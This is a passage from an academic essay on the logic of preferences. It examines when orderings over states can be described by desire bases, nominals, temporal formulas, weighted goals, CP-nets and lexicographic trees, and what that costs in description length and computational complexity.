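No base of formulas built from atoms and operators for the ordering can determine whether a or b is better. Suppose one reproduces the ordering in which b is better. The two states agree on all atoms, so swapping the labels a and b leaves the assignment of atoms unchanged. The same base must therefore also reproduce the ordering in which a is better.

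(The formula without the negation behaves even more oddly. An agent with the base {⟨≺⟩⊤} wants there to be something better than what she has. If b were better than a, her desire would be satisfied only at a, which would make a better than b. The only ordering that reproduces itself is the tie, in which her desire is never satisfied.)

There is no circle in a preference-based treatment, because the modeller supplies the ordering first. Souza and colleagues can therefore use a formula of this type, φ ∧ ¬⟨≺⟩φ in the notation used here, to pick out the most desirable φ-states, and then define desires in terms of that formula. In priority graphs, by contrast, Souza and Moreira admit only propositional formulas, so the circle cannot arise.

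Operators for something other than desire can sometimes separate the states without circularity. Lorini, for example, has a separate ranking of states by plausibility. If Alice considers b more plausible than a, the formula "no state is more plausible than this one" can be true at b and false at a, and a base containing it ranks b higher, as Alice does. But it would represent her as wanting whatever is most likely to happen, when she wants a light kitchen.

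### Naming the states

In Lorini's models, formulas called nominals each name a single state. Every state has a nominal and no two states share one, so formulas can distinguish any two states. If y is a nominal for b, the base {y} ranks b above a, and we can tell where y is true without knowing the ordering.

So nominals avoid the circularity, and with them every ordering of finitely many states has a desire base. The construction is the same as before, with nominals in place of the formulas name(w). Lorini introduces nominals to axiomatise certain ways of combining his programs, and he doesn't offer them as an account of what people want.

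Nominals have a serious weakness as an account of what people want. Suppose a third house, c, comes on the market that is like b in every way, including the light. The nominal y names b, so it is false at c, and the base {y} makes c exactly as good as a. To represent Alice's liking for c, the modeller would have to ask her about it and add another name. With the base {L}, the modeller could have predicted her opinion of c from the light alone.

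Names also mean nothing outside their own model. The atom L can stand for light kitchens both in a model of Alice's town and in a model of another town. A nominal for house b will be true at some state in the second model, but there is no reason to expect that state to resemble house b.

Pointing is the everyday equivalent. The wine drinker can always say "that one, on the right", which gets her the glass she wants but wouldn't help a friend choose a bottle for her next week. She has described the glass if a description only has to pick out an option, but not if it has to convey what the option is like.

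### Treating the two states as one

Souza and Moreira avoid the problem by requiring each world to be a set of atoms, which makes every ordering describable again. Alice's houses a and b become a single state, so there is no longer any preference between them.

This loses her preference for b over a. Whether it is otherwise harmless depends on whether her ordering is complete. Suppose she can compare any two of finitely many states, and we consider only claims of the form "for every ψ-state, some φ-state is better". The truth of such a claim depends only on the best φ-state and the best ψ-state, so for each combination of atoms we can keep one of the best states and discard the rest without affecting any such claim. *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures* (2014) proves more generally that if a formula of its language is true in some model with a complete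 ordering, it is true in such a model with at most one world for each combination of atoms.

For incomplete orderings the same paper gives a counterexample, which we can restate in terms of houses. The only atoms are C and Q. Houses h1 and h2 are both affordable, but only h1 is well built. Houses h3 and h4 are both well built and beyond Alice's budget. She prefers h1 to h3 and h2 to h4, and she can't compare any other pair. Three things are then true:

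- For every well-built house beyond her budget, some affordable house is better.
- It is not the case that for every such house, some affordable, well-built house is better, because h4 has no better house of that kind.
- It is not the case that for every such house, some affordable house of poor quality is better, because h3 has no better house of that kind.

If we treat h3 and h4 as one state, the first claim can no longer be true together with the other two, because any affordable house that is better than this state is either well built or not. Merging the houses therefore changes what Alice accepts about price and quality in general, not just how she ranks two houses that have the same description.

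To support their restriction, Souza and Moreira cite a result by Andersen and colleagues that, for a logic of conditionals over linear models, every model is equivalent to one that meets the restriction. They say it isn't clear whether the result extends to orderings with gaps. Alice's four houses suggest that it doesn't. In a finite model, "for every ψ-state, some φ-state is better" is equivalent to the conditional claim that none of the best states satisfying φ or ψ is a ψ-state, so a logic of such conditionals can state all three claims.

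The restriction has a greater effect in a language with an operator for strictly better states. If C is the only atom, then C ∧ ⟨≺⟩C is true at a in the original two-state model but can't be true in any model that Souza and Moreira allow, because it requires two different C-states.

They also acknowledge a philosophical drawback. Writing about belief, they note that their agent cannot conceive of two different states of affairs that are identical in all observable respects. This may be acceptable for a machine whose sensors report only the atoms in its language, but it is a strange thing to say about Alice, who has stood in both kitchens.

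### Whose language

The conclusion of the argument always concerns a particular language, and its importance depends on whose language that is.

If the language is the theorist's, an indescribable preference may only mean that the theorist left something out. Alice can talk about light, so a modeller who gave her only C, Q and N can listen to her and add L. The theorist may also have a larger vocabulary than the agent. A chemist can distinguish the two clarets by their concentration of tannins, and a programmer can distinguish two black-and-white photographs of 100 by 100 pixels using 10,000 atoms, one for each pixel. The preferences of the wine drinker and of the person looking at faces can then be described, but in languages that neither of them speaks.

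If the language is the agent's own, the wine drinker can't order her favourite by description, explain her choice or decide in words what to look for next time. An artificial agent that acts only on a stored desire base can't prefer one of two states that satisfy the same stored formulas, so by design it can't have an indescribable preference. A designer who wants it to share Alice's taste has to give it either a word for light or some other means of ranking states.

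The argument doesn't establish the strongest conclusion, that some preferences have no description in any possible language. Any two different states in a finite model can be distinguished in some language, because we can always introduce a name for one of them. To reach that conclusion, one would have to exclude names and allow only general terms, such as "light" and "well built".

Even then, the two states would have to share every general feature, and houses and wines don't provide examples. A better candidate is a prize that goes to one of two sisters, Ann and Beth, who are alike in every general respect. In general terms, both outcomes have the same description, that one of two such sisters wins. Ann may still prefer the outcome in which she wins. "Ann wins" describes what she wants, but no language without names can describe it.

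## Preferences over infinitely many possibilities

With finitely many states, a few new atoms or names are enough to describe any ordering. Orderings in infinite models are harder to describe, because each formula is still finite.

### An endless chain

Suppose a saver's bank balance can be any whole number of pounds, with negative numbers for debts, and another pound is always better. There is one state for each balance, so no state is best or worst. The language has no atom for money, and its atoms for other matters, such as whether she is married, have the same truth values at every state. Any desire base in this language therefore makes all balances equally good, as C, Q and N did for two houses with the same atoms.

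In the example with two houses, the formula "no state is better than this one" is true at the better house and false at the other. No formula distinguishes the saver's balances in this way, even if we add operators for worse states. Let ⟨≽⟩φ mean that φ is true at some state no better than the current one, and ⟨≻⟩φ that φ is true at some strictly worse state. In a language with these operators as well as ⟨≼⟩, ⟨≺⟩ and E, every formula still has the same truth value at every balance.

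The proof uses a bisimulation, which is a way of linking states so that linked states can copy each other's moves. Van Benthem and colleagues require the following:

- Linked states have the same atoms.
- If s and t are linked and s′ is at least as good as s, then some t′ at least as good as t is linked to s′. The same holds for "strictly better", and with s and t exchanged.
- Every state is linked to some state.

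For the backward-looking operators we add the same condition for worse states. Linked states then satisfy the same formulas, which we prove by induction on the length of formulas. Suppose s is linked to t and ⟨≺⟩φ is true at s. Then φ is true at some state s′ better than s, and s′ is linked to some state t′ better than t. Since φ is shorter than ⟨≺⟩φ, we have already shown that linked states agree on it, so φ is true at t′ and ⟨≺⟩φ is true at t. The proof for the other operators is similar.

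Suppose we link every balance to every balance. The same atoms are true at every balance. From any balance one can stay put, go up a pound or go down a pound, and the resulting balance is linked to every balance. All the conditions hold, so no formula separates any two balances.

The chain has to be endless in both directions. If the saver cannot borrow, zero is the worst balance, and ¬⟨≻⟩⊤ is true only there. Three pounds is then the only balance from which exactly three steps down are possible, and every other balance likewise has its own formula.

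The same kind of link connects the endless chain to a single state that is strictly better than itself, which the definition of strict preference rules out. No formula in the language can therefore distinguish "one can always do better" from "this is better than itself". Van Benthem and colleagues use this to prove that their axioms are complete. Their construction can produce groups in which each state is strictly better than every state in the group, including itself. They replace each group with copies arranged along the integers, a technique called bulldozing, and no formula changes its truth value.

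A stronger logic doesn't help, because adding a pound to every balance maps the chain onto itself and preserves the atoms and the ordering. Any property defined only from the atoms and the ordering therefore holds at every balance or at none.

But the English sentence "more money is better" does describe the saver's preference, because English has a word for money. If we add an atom for each whole number n, meaning that the balance is at least n pounds, the set of all these atoms generates the chain under the subset rule, though finitely many atoms would not be enough.

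### A bell that never falls silent for good

Infinitely many atoms create a separate difficulty. For example, the founder of a monastery might want its bell never to fall silent for good. For each positive whole number n, the atom pₙ means that the bell rings on day n. A state is a complete history of the bell, and every pattern of ringing and silence is possible. A history is lasting if the bell rings on infinitely many days, and ending otherwise. The founder prefers every lasting history to every ending one and is otherwise indifferent.

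Any two histories differ on some atom. If there were only finitely many atoms, this would guarantee a desire base. Here no desire base exists, because a formula can mention only finitely many days, and what happens on finitely many days never determines whether a history is lasting. The proof for the subset rule follows.

1. Suppose some base generates the preference. All lasting histories tie, so each formula in the base is true at all of them or at none.
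2. Let φ be one of these formulas and k the last day it mentions. Take any ending history u, and let v be the history that follows u up to day k and has the bell ring every day after that. Then φ has the same truth value at u and v.
3. Since v is lasting, φ has the same truth value at u as at all the lasting histories. This holds for every ending history u, so φ has the same truth value everywhere.
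4. Every formula in the base is like this, so all histories tie. But the founder does not rank them all equally.

The argument extends to any priority base in which every non-empty set of formulas has a most important member. If two lasting histories differed on some formulas in the base, the most important of these would rank one history above the other, so they would not tie. Each formula is therefore again true at all the lasting histories or at none, and the rest of the argument follows.

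That condition rules out bases in which importance increases without end, because they can make the preference relation intransitive. Suppose the base contains all the atoms, and later days are more important. The bell rings on even days in the first history, on odd days in the second, and on even days and day 1 in the third. The second history ties with each of the others, because whenever one history is better on some day, the other is better on a later day. But the third is strictly better than the first, so the relation isn't transitive.

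Even a base of this kind cannot generate the founder's preference. Suppose one did, with formulas φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. We fix an ending history e and build a new history g in stages. At stage i, we continue the days settled so far with silence for ever. The resulting history hᵢ is ending, so it ties with e, and φᵢ gives it no decisive advantage over e. Either φᵢ is not both true at hᵢ and false at e, or some more important formula is false at hᵢ and true at e. Whichever is the case depends on only finitely many days. We settle those days as they stand in hᵢ, let the bell ring on the next day, and go on to stage i + 1. The finished history g is lasting, since every stage adds a day of ringing. But no formula in the base gives g a decisive advantage over e, so g ≼ e, although the founder strictly prefers g.

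Weights also fail if their sum is finite. For any ending history, we can find a lasting history that matches it for as many days as we like, so their totals can be as close as we like. Since all lasting histories have the same total, the ending history must have that total too.

Switching to temporal logic removes the problem. This language needs only one atom, "the bell rings", which can be true on some days and false on others, and it has operators for "always" and "at some later time". The formula "always, at some later time, the bell rings" is true of exactly the lasting histories, so a base containing only this formula generates the founder's preference.

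*Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (2025) describes the comparison itself, defining a preference over infinite sequences as a relation that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, reads two sequences in parallel, one symbol from each at a time, and accepts or rejects the pair using a parity condition. Each state has a number, and under one common convention the automaton accepts if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

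A machine with three internal states can recognise the founder's preference. As it reads histories u and v day by day, it shows 2 if the bell rings in v, 1 if it rings only in u, and 0 if it rings in neither. If v is lasting, 2 keeps recurring and the machine accepts. If v is ending and u is lasting, the highest recurring number is 1 and it rejects. If both are ending, only 0 recurs and it accepts. It therefore accepts exactly when u ≼ v. Automata can also recognise relations that are not orderings, and *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) does not require a player's preference relation to be transitive.

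### When "everything else" is an infinite list

Suppose another founder would like the bell to ring on day 1, everything else being equal. "Everything else" now covers p₂, p₃ and all the later atoms. Van Benthem and colleagues include such a list in the operator. In the version used here, where Γ is a set of formulas, ⟨Γ⟩φ is true at u if φ is true at some state that is at least as good as u and agrees with u on every formula in Γ.

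If Γ is finite, the earlier language can already express ⟨Γ⟩φ. For example, if Γ contains only Q, then ⟨Γ⟩φ is equivalent to (Q ∧ ⟨≼⟩(Q ∧ φ)) ∨ (¬Q ∧ ⟨≼⟩(¬Q ∧ φ)). A set of n formulas requires up to 2ⁿ such cases. If Γ is infinite, the translation would be infinitely long, and sometimes no finite formula is equivalent. Van Benthem and colleagues prove a similar result with a model that contains every finite tree, but for the preference language, an example about a late payment is enough.

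Suppose someone is owed money. Being paid today is best, being paid tomorrow is next best, and so on. Never being paid is worse than any delay, and never being paid and also being fined is worst. The same atoms are true in every case. Let Γ contain, for each n, the formula "n successive improvements are possible", which is ⟨≺⟩ repeated n times before ⊤. Now consider the claim that some strictly better state agrees with the current one on all of Γ.

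The claim is true at the state with the fine, because never being paid is better and any number of improvements is possible from both. It is false at the state of never being paid without a fine. Every better state is a payment after some number of days, and from a delay of n days only n improvements are possible. But no formula built with ⟨≼⟩, ⟨≺⟩ and E separates the two states. A formula with n nested operators has the same truth value at all states from which at least n improvements are possible. (A backward-looking operator would separate them, since only the state with the fine has nothing below it.)

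Van Benthem and colleagues prove that linked states still satisfy the same formulas when the language includes these operators, so the saver's balances remain indistinguishable even with infinite clauses.

The logic of infinite clauses is also less well understood. Seligman and Girard (2011) point out in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* that people usually allow only a few things to vary, so the set of things held equal is typically infinite. The earlier axioms cover only finite sets. Seligman and Girard axiomatise part of the full logic, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has axiomatised it for arbitrary infinite sets.

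### More orderings than bases

The saver example needed atoms for money, and the founder example needed temporal operators. A counting argument shows that no single countable language is rich enough to express every preference. A language is countable if its formulas can be listed as a first, a second and so on, which is always possible when formulas are finite strings from a finite alphabet.

1. To specify a priority base, it is enough to answer yes or no for each formula (is it in the base?) and for each pair of formulas (is the first more important?). There are countably many questions, so there are at most 2^ℵ₀ bases, where ℵ₀ is the number of whole numbers.
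2. A history of the bell is also a yes or no for each whole number, so there are 2^ℵ₀ histories.
3. Any set of histories gives an ordering with that set on top and all other histories below. Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. So there are 2^(2^ℵ₀) orderings of the histories, which is more than 2^ℵ₀.

Most orderings therefore have no base. Attaching a numerical weight to each formula doesn't change this, since there are still only 2^ℵ₀ ways to do it. Adding temporal operators changes which orderings have a base, but the language is still countable, so the same argument applies. Avoiding this result would require uncountably many formulas, such as an atom for every set of histories, and nobody could learn such a language.

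If an agent can store only finitely many formulas, even the saver's balances can be ordered in ways that the agent's formulas cannot describe. There are 2^ℵ₀ ways to order the balances, but a countable language has only ℵ₀ finite bases.

### An ordering that nobody can write down

The counting argument doesn't produce an example, but economists studying fairness between generations have come close to one. Suppose a founder wants the bell to ring as much as possible. An extra day of ringing, with all other days unchanged, always makes a history better. No day matters more than another, so swapping what happens on two days makes no difference. She can also compare any two histories.

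*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) studies similar preferences over infinite sequences of utilities, with one utility for each generation. The preferences must be complete, transitive and indifferent to swapping generations, and must favour a sequence that gives every generation more. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had proved that such preferences exist. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows one to make infinitely many choices at once without a rule. Zame shows that the weaker choice axiom that suffices for most of economics and classical analysis is not enough to prove that these preferences exist. He also argues that no preference of this kind can be "explicitly described".

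In the founder's case, the main step is to show that her preference is not measurable. Suppose it is, and choose two histories u and v by tossing a coin for each day of each history. Then the event u ≺ v has a definite probability. Rearranging finitely many days doesn't affect whether u ≺ v, so by a theorem of Hewitt and Savage this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, v ≺ u has the same probability. The two events can't both be certain, so both have probability 0, and almost all pairs of histories tie. Some class of tied histories therefore has total probability 1. The histories in this class with silence on day 1 have total probability one half, and so do the histories obtained from them by ringing the bell that day. But these altered histories are strictly better than the originals, so they lie outside the class, and the class cannot have probability 1, a contradiction.

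She therefore has no desire base in the language of the atoms. If a base has countably many formulas, whether u ≼ v depends on countably many conditions, each about finitely many days, so the ordering is measurable. Temporal formulas and finite automata also define only measurable relations, so they can't define her ordering either.

Greinecker and Nielsen use the axiom of choice to obtain such preferences that strictly rank almost every pair, including for sequences of yes and no like the histories of the bell. Their correction, which has the same title as Zame's paper, refutes Zame's further claim that such preferences must leave almost all pairs without a strict ranking. Zame's other results stand, though Greinecker and Nielsen state the last one more cautiously, saying it is consistent with standard set theory that such preferences are not definable. Standard set theory therefore cannot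 prove of any particular definition that it picks out such preferences.

The founder can state her three wishes, but they don't single out an ordering. If she doesn't insist on comparing every pair, she can easily describe a ranking on which v is better than u if finitely many days can be rearranged so that the bell rings in v whenever it rings in u and on at least one more day. But if coin tosses determine the histories, this ranking leaves almost every pair incomparable, as Zame notes for his own version, so it would rarely help her choose. She could instead have a complete ranking, but she could not state it.

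### Finite agents and their programs

One can reply that real agents never face an infinite history directly, only finite descriptions such as "the bell rings every third day forever". If an agent works like a computer, some program computes which of any two such descriptions the agent prefers. The program is a finite text, so it describes the preference.

The reply works only if the options are given as descriptions. A program that reads a history day by day and must answer after finitely many days cannot apply the first founder's preference, because no finite part of a history shows whether the history is lasting. The automaton above describes her preference correctly but never finishes reading. If every history is a repeating pattern given as a finite text, the program only has to check whether the bell rings in the part that repeats.

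Whether people's dispositions are computable is an open question, and we can't answer it by observing their behaviour. There are 2^ℵ₀ ways to respond to all possible pairs of finite descriptions but only ℵ₀ programs, so most of these ways of responding are not computable. But a person makes only finitely many choices in a lifetime, and every finite record of choices matches the output of some program.

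It is also debatable whether a program counts as a description if the agent cannot read it. Suppose a neuroscientist has a program that predicts every choice the wine drinker makes between clarets, but no part of the program corresponds to anything the drinker wants. I think the program describes the drinker's preference, but it doesn't support treating her reasoning syntactically, because that requires formulas she can use. If a designer only wants to copy an artificial agent, the program is a sufficient description.

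The counting argument shows that some orderings are not generated by any base, but it does not show that anyone could have such an ordering as a preference. If preferring one thing to another is a disposition to choose it, a finite agent does not need an ordering of all 2^ℵ₀ histories, because it can respond only to the countably many histories that it can pick out by finite descriptions. An idealised agent with unlimited powers might have an ordering that no base generates, since the definition of a preference relation does not exclude it. But nobody could specify an example that no language can describe, because specifying the ordering would describe it in a countable language.

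## Preferences whose descriptions are too long to use

If a language has finitely many atoms and no two states agree on all of them, every ordering has a desire base, but the base may be too long to use. The proof uses one formula for each state, which lists every state at least as good as that one. For a strict ranking with twenty atoms, the base written out in full contains about eleven trillion occurrences of atoms. Rewording the formulas makes the base far shorter for some rankings, but most rankings have no short description in any language.

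### Counting the bits

With n atoms there are up to 2ⁿ states and (2ⁿ)! ways to rank them without ties. Suppose we fix a language before we know which ranking we want to describe. Each ranking needs its own description, and a computer stores a description as a string of bits. Alice's eight states have 40,320 strict rankings. There are only 32,768 strings of fifteen bits, so fifteen bits are too few and sixteen are enough. The exact figure is log₂(40,320), or about 15.3. (Allowing ties and gaps raises it to about 29.3.)

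For larger numbers of atoms, log₂((2ⁿ)!) is roughly 2ⁿ × (n − 1.44). The table compares this with two ways of describing a ranking. One lists all the states from best to worst, using n bits per state. The other gives an order of importance for the atoms and the truth value the agent wants for each, then applies the priority rule.

| Atoms | States | Bits for a typical strict ranking | Bits for a list of states | Bits for an order of importance |
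|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 15.3 | 24 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,769 | 10,240 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 19.5 million | 21.0 million | 81.1 |

These figures hold for typical rankings, not just the worst cases. There are fewer than 2⁸⁷⁵⁹ strings shorter than 8,759 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the rankings with ten atoms can have a description shorter than that. A language can have a short word for any given ranking, but only for a few rankings. For a typical ranking with twenty atoms, the plain list of states is only 8 per cent longer than the shortest description.

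People's preferences may be far from typical. If Alice judges houses by twenty features in a fixed order of importance, 81 bits describe her ranking. If her ranking were typical, she would follow no rule much shorter than a full list of the houses in order, and she could not tell us what she prefers. Asking her which of two houses is better would give us at most one bit per answer. With ten atoms she would have to answer at least 8,769 questions, which would take a whole day at ten seconds each. With twenty atoms it would take more than six years. Uckelman and Endriss (2008), in *Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation*, expect people to refuse even to rank all the subsets of five items.

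Alice could have a typical ranking without being able to report it. We can test whether a short rule fits her choices. Suppose she chooses between the houses in 200 separate pairs, and one of the 81-bit rankings matches every choice. If her ranking had no pattern, a given 81-bit ranking would match each choice with probability one half, and the chance that any of the roughly 2⁸¹ such rankings matched all 200 would be negligible.

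### A pair of shoes

Even a very small ranking can be impossible to express if the language restricts which formulas an agent may use. The person in our earlier example prefers both shoes to none, none to only the left, and only the left to only the right. Let L mean that she has the left shoe and R that she has the right one.

Suppose we try to describe her ranking with one weight for L and one for R, so that having neither shoe scores 0. A left shoe alone is worse than neither, and a right shoe alone is worse still, so both weights are negative. The pair then scores less than 0, but it should score more than 0. Adding weights for ¬L and ¬R doesn't help. Whatever the four weights are, the scores of the pair and of no shoes add up to the same total as the scores of the two single shoes. But she ranks the pair and no shoes above either single shoe, so the first total should be larger.

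Adding a weight for the conjunction L ∧ R fixes this. With −1 for L, −2 for R and +4 for L ∧ R, the pair scores 1, no shoes 0, the left shoe alone −1 and the right shoe alone −2.

### Which formulas give which utilities

Computer scientists call a formula with a weight a weighted goal. A utility function assigns a number to each state, here by the weights rule. In *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang show which utility functions result from different restrictions on the formulas and weights. Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues extend these results in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (2009), and the table gives the main ones. In the table, ⊤ counts as a conjunction of no atoms, so a goal can add a constant to the utility of every state.

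| Formulas allowed | Weights allowed | Utility functions obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms and negated atoms | any | those in which each atom adds or subtracts a fixed amount |
| Conjunctions of at most k atoms | any | those in which atoms interact only in groups of up to k |
| Conjunctions of any number of atoms | any | all |
| Formulas without ¬ | positive | those that are never negative and never fall when one more atom becomes true |
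| All formulas | positive | those that are never negative |

The shoe ranking needs groups of two. If someone wants a stool with all three legs and is indifferent between stools with fewer, their ranking needs a group of three.

With conjunctions of atoms, each utility function has exactly one set of weights. The weight of L ∧ R, for example, is the utility of the pair minus the weights of ⊤, L and R. So −1, −2 and +4 are the only possible weights for the scores 1, 0, −1 and −2.

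Some of the limits these papers prove concern only the numbers, not the ranking. Disjunctions with positive weights cannot give the pair a utility of 1 and every other state 0. But if L ∨ R, L ∨ ¬R and ¬L ∨ R each have weight 1, the pair scores 3 and every other state scores 2, which gives the same ranking. A modeller who needs only the ranking can ignore this limit, but it may matter to one who needs to weigh risks or add up several people's utilities.

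### How long the list of goals becomes

Two languages can express the same preferences but need descriptions of very different lengths. Suppose a buyer wants a house with none of twenty defects and finds all other houses equally bad. In a language with negation, one conjunction of twenty negated atoms describes this preference. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that a language with only conjunctions of unnegated atoms needs all 1,048,576 possible conjunctions, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1.

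The buyer could also solve the problem with disjunction, by giving a weight of 1 to ⊤ and −1 to "the house has at least one of the defects". So the example does not show that negation saves space in a language that already has both "and" and "or". Chevaleyre and colleagues conjectured that negation does save space in such a language, but three years later Uckelman and colleagues still listed the effect of dropping negation as an open question.

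They did show that conjunctions of atoms and negated atoms are not always enough to keep the description short. Suppose a host with n people to invite wants an even number of guests, so that everyone has a dancing partner. A single formula that uses "and", "or" and "not" freely can express this with about n² occurrences of atoms. With conjunctions alone, the number of goals must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c√n, for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in n.

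An explicit table of states is sometimes shorter than a list of goals. If a child wants exactly one of twenty puppies, a table that lists only the states with nonzero utility has twenty rows, while expressing the same preference with conjunctions of atoms takes 1,048,575 goals. If the child wants as many puppies as possible, twenty goals are enough, and the table has 1,048,575 rows. Neither language is shorter in general, so which one a modeller should use depends on what people are likely to want.

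The number of goals needed also depends on the rule for combining weights. Under the sum rule, twenty atoms with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on generate a strict ranking of all 1,048,576 states. In their 2008 paper, Uckelman and Endriss instead let the utility of a state be the largest weight among the goals true there. Each level of utility must then be the weight of some goal, so the same ranking needs 1,048,576 goals.

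### Finding the best state

Comparing two states by weighted goals is easy, because a program only has to check which goals each state satisfies and add up their weights. Finding the best state is usually much harder. Suppose another host gives each possible guest a weight of 1 and each pair who would quarrel a weight of −2. Her best guest list is the largest group in which nobody would quarrel. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, and nobody knows a method that always finds the largest such group quickly.

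Uckelman and colleagues show that such cases are typical. For most of their languages, deciding whether some state reaches a given level of utility is NP-complete. A proposed state can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The problem is already NP-complete for conjunctions of two atoms with weights of either sign, as on the guest list, and for positive weights if the goals may be conjunctions, or disjunctions, of two atoms or negated atoms.

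Only two of their languages, along with the sublanguages of those two, avoid this problem. In the first, every goal is an atom or a negated atom, so one can decide each atom separately. In the second, no goal contains a negation and all weights are positive, so making every atom true is always best. Neither language can describe the shoe ranking. The second cannot because adding a shoe, whether the first or the second, never makes the outcome worse in that language.

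The maximum rule makes the best state easier to find, because one only has to find the goal with the largest weight and make it true. This assumes that every goal can be true in some state, and finding such a state may itself be hard when the goal is a complicated formula. But the maximum rule needs a much longer list of goals for any ranking with many levels.

### CP-nets

People often find it easier to state conditional preferences than to assign numerical weights. A conditional preference network (CP-net) records such preferences in a diagram and a set of tables. In the diagram, arrows lead to each atom from the atoms that affect the agent's preference about it. The atom's table has one row for each combination of those atoms' truth values, and each row gives the agent's preference about the atom in that case, everything else being equal.

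The earlier example of the raincoat fits a network with two atoms and one arrow, from rain to the coat.

| Atom | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none | no rain over rain |
| Coat | rain | coat over no coat |
| Coat | no rain | no coat over coat |

Each row shows whether changing one atom makes things better or worse. One state is at least as good as another if a chain of worsening changes leads from the first to the second. If there is no rain and no coat, putting on the coat makes things worse, then rain makes them worse still, and then taking off the coat makes them worse again. This chain passes through all four states, so the network generates the complete ranking.

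Most networks leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. If Alice unconditionally prefers C to ¬C, Q to ¬Q and N to ¬N, her network has no arrows. It gives the same ordering as the subset rule does for the base {C, Q, N}, and so leaves the same pairs unranked.

If the arrows form no cycle, finding the best state is easy. One follows the arrows and gives each atom the value the agent prefers, given the values already chosen. In the example, this gives no rain and then no coat. Comparing two states is much harder, because there may be very many chains to try. Weighted goals differ from CP-nets in that comparing two states is easy and finding the best one is hard.

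Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, collect what is known about how hard it is to compare two states. The comparison is fast if the diagram is a polytree, meaning it has no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. But it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even for some quite restricted networks whose arrows never form a cycle.

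The tables can also become long. Suppose a buyer wants to sign a contract only if all twenty documents are in order. Her preference about signing depends on twenty atoms, so its table has 2²⁰ rows. The same preference can be written as 21 separate statements: she prefers to sign if all the documents are in order, and for each document, she prefers not to sign if it is not in order.

### Shoes again

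In a CP-net for the shoes, the arrows go both ways. She prefers having the left shoe if she has the right one and prefers not having it otherwise, and the same holds for the right shoe. This network ranks four of the six pairs of states, putting both shoes and no shoes above each single shoe. It doesn't rank both shoes against no shoes, or the left shoe alone against the right shoe alone.

Fargier and Mengin use this same ranking, with abstract letters in place of shoes, to show that no set of statements that each change a single atom can generate it, so no other network with a circle of arrows would do better. The pair and no shoes are neighbours in the ranking but differ on two atoms. A chain that changes one atom at a time would have to pass through a state ranked between them, and there is no such state.

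The same reasoning shows how few complete rankings CP-nets can generate. In a strict ranking that comes from a CP-net, consecutive states must differ on exactly one atom. Eight of the 24 strict rankings of four states meet this condition, including the one for the raincoat, as do 144 of the 40,320 strict rankings of Alice's eight states. Alice's own ranking, from s1 down to s8, does not, because s2 and s3 differ in both quality and neighbourhood.

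These preferences can be described if a statement may compare states that differ in several atoms. Three statements are enough for the shoes: the pair is preferred to neither shoe, neither shoe to the left shoe alone, and the left shoe alone to the right shoe alone. Every ordering of finitely many states then has a description, since one can list its comparisons.

Another useful addition is a clause that lets other atoms differ rather than holding them equal. "An affordable house is better than one beyond my budget, whatever else differs" expresses Alice's strong desire for C in one statement. Without such a clause, Fargier and Mengin's translation uses 3ⁿ statements, where n is the number of other atoms, or about 3.5 billion statements for twenty other atoms.

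The drawback is slower reasoning. In the full language of conditional statements, many questions about the resulting ordering are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Even without the richer statements, checking whether a set of statements contains a cycle, which makes different states tie, can be this hard.

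### Trees

A lexicographic tree is as fast to use as the priority rule, but it allows importance to vary. To compare two states, one starts at the top of the tree and goes down until reaching an atom on which the states differ. The preference stored there determines which state is preferred.

If Alice cares more about neighbourhood than quality when she can afford a house, but more about quality when she can't, no fixed order of importance describes her preferences. A tree can describe them. It has affordability (C) at the top, then neighbourhood (N) followed by quality (Q) on the branch for affordable houses, and Q followed by N on the other branch. Comparing two houses takes at most three steps, or at most n steps with n atoms.

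Trees of this kind can't represent the shoe ranking either. If L were at the top, the two states with a left shoe would have to both rank above, or both rank below, the two states without one, but having no shoes ranks between having the pair and having only the left shoe. Putting R at the top fails too, because having no shoes and having only the left shoe both rank between having the pair and having only the right shoe.

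Fargier and Mengin allow a node of the tree to contain several atoms, together with an ordering of all their combinations, so a single node for both shoes can contain the whole ranking. They observe that a tree can represent any preorder (any reflexive and transitive relation) if all the atoms are put into one node. With twenty atoms, however, that node is an explicit table of 1,048,576 states, and the tree does nothing to shorten the description. Trees with at most k atoms in each node avoid such large tables, and each increase in k lets them represent more orderings.

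If we assume that an agent's preferences are lexicographic, we can also infer a great deal from a few answers. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, give an example with flights that differ in airline, time and class. A traveller prefers a day flight in economy with KLM to a night flight in business class with KLM, and finds that night flight at least as good as a day flight in economy with LAN. If she decides by one fixed order of importance, the airline must come first, so she prefers every KLM flight to every LAN flight, which gives sixteen comparisons from two answers. Wilson and George prove that a program can draw such inferences quickly even from quite varied kinds of statement.

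The inference can be wrong if the assumption is false. Suppose she values a day flight at 10, business class at 9 and KLM at 2, and adds these values up. She would then give the same two answers but prefer a day flight in economy with LAN (10) to a night flight in economy with KLM (2). As Wilson and George acknowledge, lexicographic models rule out such trade-offs.

### Coverage, length and speed

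The table shows how many of the 40,320 strict rankings of Alice's eight states each language can generate, and how hard two common tasks become as the number of atoms grows.

| Description | Strict rankings covered | Comparing two states | Finding the best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on single atoms | 96 | easy | easy |
| CP-nets | 144 | hard in general | easy without circles |
| Trees with one atom per node | 1,536 | easy | easy |
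| Weights on any formulas | 40,320 | easy | hard in general |
| List of all the states | 40,320 | easy, given the list | easy, given the list |

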